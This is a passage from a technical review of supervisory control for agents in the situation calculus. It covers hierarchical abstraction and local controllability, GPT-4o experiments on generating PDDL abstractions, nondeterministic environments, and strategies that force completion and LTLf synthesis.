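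Banihashemi and colleagues remark that one direction of (b) follows from (a), and they state their first theorem with (a) alone. This is a mistake. Suppose there is only one high-level action, marked controllable, and its program is a single uncontrollable action u. The sets to compare in (a) are the empty set and the set with that one action. Both are controllable at both levels, so (a) holds. But the high-level supervisor can keep the agent idle, while the low-level one can't because u may happen. The theorem needs both parts of the assumption, and their main results do require both.

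### How demanding is local controllability?

A simple way to satisfy it is to use only controllable low-level actions in the programs for controllable high-level actions, and to make each refinement of an uncontrollable high-level action a single uncontrollable low-level action. The logistics example follows this pattern. The courier example does too if the modeller replaces α and β with three high-level actions: a controllable handover and two uncontrollable arrivals.

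The pattern is stricter than necessary. Suppose a truck may get a flat tyre on road i, which the driver then fixes. One could write route A as

```
i; ( nil | ( flatTyre; fix ) ); a
```

and treat route C likewise. Both ways of driving route A still count as route A, so the supervisor can allow it and block route C as before.

But this works only if the high-level theory doesn't need to record that the tyre went flat. If a rule forbids late priority shipments and a flat tyre makes them late, the two refinements of route A have different effects, and the abstraction is no longer sound. The flat tyre also can't become a high-level action of its own, because refinements must not interrupt one another. The modeller would have to divide the route into separate roads, losing much of the benefit of having routes.

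Local controllability is easy to satisfy when accidents happen between high-level actions, but much harder when they happen during one, as real accidents tend to. Banihashemi and colleagues leave open how to verify local controllability for a given pair of theories. For a finite model, one could check it configuration by configuration, looking at refinements of a single high-level action each time.

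### Building the low-level supervisor step by step

Under these assumptions, Banihashemi and colleagues state four results for any two bisimilar models.

1. For every controllable set of high-level runs, some controllable set of low-level runs refines exactly those runs.
2. If a set of low-level runs is controllable, so is the set of high-level runs that it refines.
3. The high-level MPS is the abstract version of the low-level MPS. To get the low-level specification, one replaces each action in the high-level specification by its program and each fluent by its formula.
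4. One can build the low-level MPS by refining the high-level MPS one action at a time, without losing any runs.

The third result follows from the first two. The high-level MPS has a controllable refinement that obeys the translated rule, so the low-level MPS must contain that refinement. In the other direction, the high-level runs that correspond to those of the low-level MPS form a controllable set that obeys the original rule, so the high-level MPS must contain them.

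In the dissertation, Banihashemi proves these results only for sets of runs with a maximum length and leaves longer runs for future work. The 2018 paper states them without this restriction. The restriction matters for an agent that may make any number of deliveries. Strictly speaking, it also matters for the printed logistics example, where the agent can repeat the delivery forever. It is probably not essential, because after each completed high-level action, local controllability provides a controllable set of refinements for the actions allowed next, and one can chain these sets together however long the runs are.

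The fourth result gives a procedure.

```
Let E be the set of complete runs of the high-level MPS.
Repeat
    1. If E contains the empty run, let the agent stop if it wants to.
    2. Collect the high-level actions that begin some run in E.
    3. Allow the largest controllable set of refinements of these actions.
    4. When the agent completes a refinement, read off the high-level
       action and replace E by what may follow that action in E.
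```

Step 3 is an ordinary supervision problem, except that the supervisor only has to look ahead to the end of the current high-level action. It can solve the problem while the agent is running, so it never has to work out refinements for routes the agent doesn't take.

In the logistics example, computing a supervisor directly at the low level means checking both [i, a] and [i, c], and rejecting [i, c] only after looking ahead to the delays at L3. The procedure starts with route C already excluded, so it checks only [i, a].

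The difference grows with the length of the task. Suppose an agent performs ten high-level actions, always has two to choose from, and can carry out each in three ways. It then has 6¹⁰ (about 60 million) possible low-level runs but only 2¹⁰ (1,024) high-level ones. Once the high-level MPS is known, the supervisor has to consider at most six refinements at each of the ten steps. The benefit is smaller than this for finite models, where many runs may pass through the same configurations.

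Using a simpler model may bring a more fundamental gain when the low-level model is infinite. If the high-level theory is propositional, so that its fluents don't range over infinitely many objects, it has finitely many states even if the low-level theory doesn't. The elimination algorithm then works at the high level, provided one can compute the refinements of single actions.

Banihashemi and colleagues write that the step-by-step supervisor "will generally be much easier to compute". They support this with an argument about the size of the search and report no implementation or timings. They also suggest that the supervision operator with search could replace the MPS, but the published operator sometimes allows too much, so using the MPS itself is safer.

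The high-level specification can use only the terms of the high-level theory, which limits the rules it can express. It can't forbid road b2, because the theory has no term for roads, and it can't treat same-day and two-day shipments differently, because both count as priority. Banihashemi and colleagues plan to add low-level rules in future work.

Control theorists had already developed hierarchical supervision for automata. In Banihashemi's account, Wonham summarises strings of low-level events as single high-level events and uses a similar form of local controllability. To keep the supervisor from getting stuck, Wonham also requires that the system can always extend a low-level string to match any possible continuation of its high-level summary. Bisimulation serves much the same purpose in the situation calculus.

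### When some facts are unknown

These results compare one high-level model with one low-level model, each of which fixes all the facts. Banihashemi and colleagues also discuss a case where some facts are unknown. If the high-level MPS is the same in every model of the high-level theory and the abstraction is sound, one can refine the MPS in every low-level model.

For example, suppose nobody knows whether shipment 123 travels at night. Route B is possible either way because b1 is always open, so the high-level MPS stays the same. Its refinement includes b2 in the worlds where it is night and omits b2 in the others. An agent that doesn't know the time can always take b1.

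But if the high-level theory leaves open whether the shipment has priority, the high-level MPS blocks route C in some models and allows it in others, so there is no single supervisor to refine. Banihashemi and colleagues point out that the low-level theory usually contains more information than the high-level one. Here it records that the shipment is express, and the modeller could add the missing fact to the high-level theory.

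Agents that sense need the online MPS, and Banihashemi and colleagues leave its hierarchical version for future work. They have, however, extended abstraction to such agents for planning. In one example from the dissertation, a travel planner checks whether a customer can get an upgrade. At the low level, this takes two queries, one about air miles and one about promotions, and the answer is yes if either reply is positive. The abstraction stays sound as long as the low-level agent learns at least as much from the two replies as the high-level agent does from its single answer. The planner can then refine a high-level strategy piece by piece, including its branches for different answers.

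### Where the simpler model comes from

So far, someone has had to write both theories and the mapping by hand. In *Agent Abstraction via Forgetting in the Situation Calculus*, Luo, Liu and colleagues derive the high-level theory from the low-level theory and the mapping. They add axioms that describe the bisimulation, then "forget" all the low-level symbols. Forgetting a symbol removes it from the theory but keeps every consequence that doesn't mention it.

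Not every mapping allows this. In one example, block B2 lies on block B1, and the high-level action *moveany* moves any number of blocks to the table. The only high-level fluent is true when all the blocks are on the table. Moving no blocks leaves it false and moving B2 makes it true, so no deterministic high-level action fits. The mapping works if *moveany* has to end with all the blocks on the table.

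In another example, the only high-level fluent is true when at least one block is on the table. B1 is on the table, and B2 is either on B1 or also on the table. The fluent is true in both cases, but the agent can move B2 to the table only if B2 is on B1, so no precondition written in high-level terms can distinguish the two cases. Luo and colleagues therefore require that the current high-level fluents determine when each high-level action is possible and what it does.

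For mappings that meet this requirement, forgetting provably yields a sound and complete theory. Complete means that every high-level model also has a bisimilar low-level one, so anything that follows from the low-level theory and can be stated in high-level terms also follows from the high-level theory. The resulting axioms may need second-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as objects. In the propositional case, one can always compute them.

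Other methods produce high-level theories that include numbers. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) uses integer arithmetic in the high-level theory. *An Automatic Sound and Complete Abstraction Method for Generalized Planning* (2025) replaces groups of interchangeable objects with counters. Its guarantee covers a restricted class of domains, in which no action changes a counter by more than one.

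A computer can sometimes check an abstraction that somebody has already written. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022) studies plans that have to work for a whole family of similar problems, such as clearing a block however many others lie on top of it. It gives a condition that guarantees soundness and that first-order theorem provers can check. Using the solver Z3, their system verified abstractions for seven domains, each within seconds. Banihashemi and colleagues note that the condition applies when the programs behind the high-level actions are deterministic and contain no loops. This would exclude route B, because it includes a choice between two roads.

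### Asking a language model for an abstraction

These methods all start from a mapping or a finished abstraction, or cover only a restricted class of domains. In their 2025 experiments, Banihashemi and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o a purpose in plain English, such as abstracting over kinds of transport and accommodation. The model also received a short description and a planning domain and problem in PDDL, the standard language for planning tasks. It had to return a simpler domain and problem. For this purpose, it should merge booking a hotel and booking an Airbnb into booking accommodation, and leave the rooms unchanged.

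They wrote 35 new benchmarks and ran each five times. One program checked the syntax of the results and another searched for a plan. Human experts then compared each result with a reference abstraction and scored how well the model had made the necessary changes. The table shows their average scores for each benchmark category.

| What the model had to simplify | Benchmarks | Worked example in the prompt | Average score | Lowest and highest |
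|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, such as a room's view | 10 | no | nearly 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Alternative actions | 8 | no | 91% | 75%, 100% |
| Alternative actions | 8 | yes | 97% | 87%, 100% |
| Sequences of actions | 11 | yes | 80% | 48%, 100% |
| Alternative sequences of actions | 6 | yes | 61% | 44%, 70% |

GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at merging the fluents that go with them. It often kept several low-level conditions where one high-level condition would have been enough, or joined them with "or", which the prompt had forbidden. It also sometimes merged too many actions. For a robot that goes to a restaurant, collects an order, goes to the client's home and hands the order over, the model might return a single action for picking up and delivering, where the experts expected two.

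The logistics example would be one of the harder cases because some of its high-level actions stand for sequences and others for alternatives. Delivered also combines two conditions with "and", while Delayed combines two with "or". But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are much stronger, so the scores are a poor guide to how well a language model could do this task now.

Banihashemi and colleagues did not ask for a refinement mapping or formally check that the results were sound, but they describe how such a check could be done. Their planning problems have finitely many objects and a fully specified initial state, so a model checker should be able to test soundness and completeness once there is a mapping.

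A supervisor needs the mapping even more than a planner does, because it has to recognise which high-level action the agent is carrying out. It must also determine which high-level actions it can block. The PDDL domains in these experiments contain no uncontrollable actions, and the soundness tests don't cover controllability. An abstraction could therefore pass every test and still wrongly treat "morning delivery" as something a supervisor can choose.

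## What if the environment works against the agent?

Even if a model marks every uncontrollable action correctly, supervision still depends on the assumption that no action will leave the agent's own program unable to finish. Banihashemi and colleagues justify it because the exogenous actions they have in mind are mainly sensor reports and requests "rather than the actions of an adversary". They leave adversaries for future work.

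For reports and requests, the modeller can usually make the assumption true by writing a program that can finish after any of them. The travel planner, for instance, can report failure if every hotel is full. Accidents are harder. Take a driver with the program

```
drive; ( arrive | ( flat; fix; arrive ) )
```

where a flat tyre is uncontrollable and fixing it requires a spare. Suppose the driver has no spare and the specification permits everything. The only complete run is [drive, arrive]. The 2012 test for controllability ignores the flat tyre because the agent can't finish after it, so the maximally permissive supervisor (MPS) allows the drive. If the tyre then goes flat, the driver is stuck.

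If the driver has a spare but the specification forbids fixing tyres, the supervisor blocks the drive. This is because the driver could use the spare to finish after a flat, so the test takes the flat into account. Under the published definition, then, the supervisor blocks the drive when a repair is forbidden but not when it is impossible. Under the stricter test, which counts all the agent's partial runs, it blocks the drive in both cases.

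### Being able to finish is not the same as finishing

The stricter test still doesn't guarantee that a task gets done. Consider

```
u∗; c
```

where u is uncontrollable. For example, u could be a customer changing an order and c the shop sending it. However many changes the customer has made, the shop can still send the order and stop. The program is therefore non-blocking, and a supervisor with no rule to enforce has nothing to block. But the customer may go on changing the order forever.

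Non-blocking means that some way to finish exists at every point, but completion is guaranteed only if every way of continuing finishes. Non-blocking does guarantee completion if we assume fairness, which here means that if the shop keeps getting the chance to send the order, it eventually does. Alternatively, the shop could refuse a fourth change, but the modeller has to be sure that the shop can refuse.

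A rule about individual runs can't express non-blocking. The programs `while True do u` and `u∗; c` both allow an endless run of u's, but only `u∗; c` can finish, so the run alone doesn't show whether finishing was possible. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, point out that one therefore can't simply compile away the non-blocking requirement when translating supervision into the usual games between a system and its environment. They use obliging games instead, where the system has to win and also leave its opponent a way to cooperate.

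### Tasks without end

Some tasks are not supposed to finish. Suppose a guard robot has the program

```
while True do ( enter; ( leave | alarm ) )
```

where the alarm is uncontrollable and the specification forbids it. De Giacomo and colleagues consider only finite action sequences, and their MPS contains only complete runs. This program may never stop, so it has no complete runs, and the MPS is empty under any specification.

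For agents that act without looking ahead, De Giacomo and colleagues suggest replacing δi & δs in the definition of the MPS with cl(δi & δs), the version that may stop at any point. Any finite part of a patrol then counts as complete.

Taken literally, this replacement is not enough for the guard. The test for controllability still uses the good runs of δi, and an endless program has none. The test therefore ignores every uncontrollable action, and the supervisor lets the robot enter even though an alarm may follow. The remedy is to use cl(δi) in the test as well. The sequence [enter, alarm] then counts as a good run of the agent, and the supervisor blocks the entry. (De Giacomo and colleagues discuss the construct alongside agents whose partial runs are all good, for which this problem doesn't arise.)

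Even with this repair, closure works only for prohibitions. Suppose a rule says that the robot must return to its charger again and again. No finite sequence breaks this rule, because the robot could always recharge later, so the supervisor never blocks an action because of it. Enforcing the rule requires a theory of infinite runs. Control theorists have developed such theories for finite automata, as in Majumdar and Schmuck's algorithm.

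### Giving the environment its own move

In the ordinary situation calculus, each action has exactly one outcome. A modeller can represent an unreliable action as two actions, one for success and one for failure, but this hides that the agent doesn't choose which one happens. The modeller can also add an exogenous action for each outcome, which works but takes a lot of bookkeeping.

*The Nondeterministic Situation Calculus* (De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2021) gives every action an extra argument e for the environment's reaction. The agent performs A(x), the environment chooses e, and together they produce the system action A(x, e). Each system action has a single outcome, so successor state axioms and regression work as before. The axioms must also satisfy two requirements, which use Poss_ag(A(x), s) to mean that the agent can perform A(x) in s.

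```
Poss(A(x, e), s)   ⊃  Poss_ag(A(x), s)
Poss_ag(A(x), s)   ⊃  ∃e. Poss(A(x, e), s)
```

Under the first condition, whether the agent can act doesn't depend on the environment's reaction. Under the second, the environment always has a reaction available, so it can't block an action. It also reacts exactly once to each action, so the customer in this model can't keep changing an order forever unless the shop keeps giving the customer a turn.

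### A strategy that works whatever happens

A strategy f assigns each situation either an agent action or the special action *stop*. Since a situation is a history, f can depend on every earlier reaction. De Giacomo and Lespérance define when a strategy is certain to complete a program δ.

```
AgtCanForceBy(δ, s, f) holds if
    f(s) = stop  and  Final(δ, s)
or  f(s) is another agent action A,
    δ can perform A in s with at least one reaction, and
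    for every reaction e with which δ can perform A in s,
        AgtCanForceBy(δ′, do(A(e), s), f) holds
        for some program δ′ that may then remain
and it holds in no other case.
```

The agent chooses its action, and the environment chooses the worst reaction for the agent. If the program leaves open what remains to be done, that choice is also made in the agent's favour. A strategy can therefore complete some programs that are not situation-determined, such as "go forward any number of times, then go forward once more".

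In their running example, an agent moves along a track. The action *fwd* has two possible reactions, which move it one or two places forward, and *bk* always moves it one place back. Suppose it starts at position 0 and has the program

```
( fwd | bk )∗; (pos = 2)?
```

so it may stop only at position 2. The positions from which it can force completion build up in rounds.

| Round | Positions added | Why |
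|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | the agent can stop |
| 1 | 3 | bk leads to 2 |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | fwd from 1 leads to 2 or 3, and bk from 4 leads to 3 |
| 3 | 0 and 5 | fwd from 0 leads to 1 or 2, and bk from 5 leads to 4 |

The strategy is to go forward if the position is below 2, back if it is above 2, and stop at 2. From position 0 this takes at most three actions. In the worst case, the agent moves one place, then two, then back one.

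A strategy that instead goes back from position 1 is never stuck, because the next *fwd* could always move the agent two places and finish the task. But if the environment always makes *fwd* move one place, the agent moves between 0 and 1 forever. The last line of the definition excludes this strategy because no finite chain of steps establishes that it completes the program.

A strategy can guarantee completion without a limit on how long it takes. In a variant where *fwd* can move the agent any positive number of places, the first strategy still always finishes, but nobody can say in advance how far the agent will have to go back.

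The algorithm that computes a supervisor also works backwards from points where the agent may stop. However, it accepts a point if any action leads closer to finishing, including one that only the environment can perform. AgtCanForceBy requires the agent to have an action for which every reaction by the environment leads closer to finishing.

### Leaving options open or choosing one

The two approaches can be compared on a map from *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, where a driver has to get from location 11 to location 13. The environment has two possible reactions to each drive, a flat tyre or none. Only locations 21, 22 and 31 have spares, and the driver can't leave a location while a tyre is flat.

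The shortest route goes through 12, where a flat would leave the driver stuck. That makes the route a weak plan, which can succeed or fail depending on what the environment does, whereas a strong plan always succeeds.

If the reactions are uncontrollable actions for the supervisor and no other rule applies, the published definition allows the route through 12, because it does not account for flats that leave the driver stuck. The stricter version gives the following options when the tyre is sound.

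| Location | Roads lead to | The stricter supervisor allows | A strong plan chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12, 21 | 21 | 21 |
| 21 | 11, 12, 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 31 | 21, 22 | 21, 22 | 22 |
| 22 | 12, 13, 31 | 13, 31 | 13 |
| 13 | 12, 22 | 22, or stopping | stopping |

(The strategy printed in the paper doesn't reach 13. It drives only to unvisited locations with a spare, so it brings the driver to 22 and then waits there forever. It needs an exception for the destination, where a flat no longer matters.)

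The supervisor lets the driver turn back at 31 and 22, which suits a driver who has errands the specification doesn't mention. If the only aim is to get the car to 13, the extra options are useless, and a driver who keeps turning back will never arrive. A supervisor makes sense when the agent has its own reasons for choosing and will finish if it can, but a strategy is better when the task has to get done and nobody needs the other options.

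Combining the two is difficult. Turning back at 31 any fixed number of times and then continuing is also a strong plan, but a supervisor that offered the road back every time would allow the driver to turn back forever.

This problem doesn't arise for rules that only prohibit something. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) notes that such rules always have a maximally permissive strategy, meaning one that includes every winning strategy. For games in general, it guarantees only a strategy that includes all memoryless winning strategies, whose choices depend only on the current state. On this map, that leaves a single road at each location. *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) describes the same loss in its own algorithm, which excludes strategies that linger before moving closer to the goal.

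Zhu and De Giacomo (2022) come closest to combining the two in *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Strategies for LTLf Specifications*. For specifications in LTLf, which is linear temporal logic for finite runs, they compute the whole set of winning strategies at once, and the agent chooses among them as it goes. They prove that a maximally permissive strategy exists even when the agent has to reach a goal, and find that computing it takes little more work than computing a single strategy.

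On the map, this means the driver may turn back any finite number of times. A supervisor that only blocks actions can't enforce that condition exactly, for the same reason that the guards of Alechina and colleagues can't enforce "eventually p". It has to limit how many times the driver turns back or rely on the driver to go on eventually.

*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) also establishes a more general formal link between the two fields' problems. But translating between them can lose the freedom that supervision is meant to preserve. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) gives an example in which the resulting controller enables at most one controllable event in each state.

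### Temporal goals for first-order programs

In ordinary LTLf synthesis, the environment and the agent each control a fixed, finite set of true-or-false variables. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) defines a winning strategy as one whose outcome satisfies the formula for every infinite sequence of the environment's choices. Hofmann and Claßen extend this kind of synthesis to Golog programs in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*.

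The environment may act any number of times in a row. A policy allows a set of actions, which always includes the environment's own, and the environment picks one of them. The set may be empty only if the program may stop.

The policy also has to be terminating. In any endless execution, the agent must keep returning to points where the program may stop and the policy selects no agent action. Hofmann and Claßen assume that the environment eventually stops at such a point. The program `u∗; c` has no terminating policy, because an endless run of u's never reaches such a point. The program `u; c` has a terminating policy, which is to wait for u and then perform c. The definition allows this policy even though it fails if the environment never performs u.

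To find a policy, they build a graph of the game. Each state records the kind of world the agent is in, the effects of the actions so far, the remaining program, and what the goal still requires. The three restrictions described earlier, on the logic, the axioms and the choice of objects, keep this graph finite.

Searching backwards from states where the goal holds isn't quite enough, because a robot may clear every dirty dish and then somebody may put down another. The algorithm guesses a set of finished states and checks whether the agent can always get back to it, whatever the environment does. If not, it tries another set. It will always find a policy if one exists, but each additional finished state in which the goal holds doubles the number of possible sets.

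The goal in the dish experiments was to reach a point after which no dirty dishes remain. People could put down each dish only once, so the environment eventually ran out of moves. Adding a dish made the problem harder than adding a room did. Two rooms with one dish took 69 seconds, less than half as long as one room with two dishes. Hofmann and Claßen attribute this to the program, which has more choices of dish than of room, with the dish choices inside inner loops.

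In the warehouse, the robot had to move the contents of a box to another shelf without breaking them, and it could put bubble wrap in the box first. For one box, the policy used 46 of the 162 states in the graph.

A policy may depend on facts that the robot doesn't know, such as whether the box contains anything fragile. It could use bubble wrap in worlds with fragile objects and skip it in the others. In this example the robot can always use bubble wrap, but the definition doesn't guarantee that a single policy works in every world. De Giacomo and Lespérance identify the same problem for their strategies, noting that an agent with incomplete information needs one strategy that works in every possible world and that finding one is difficult.
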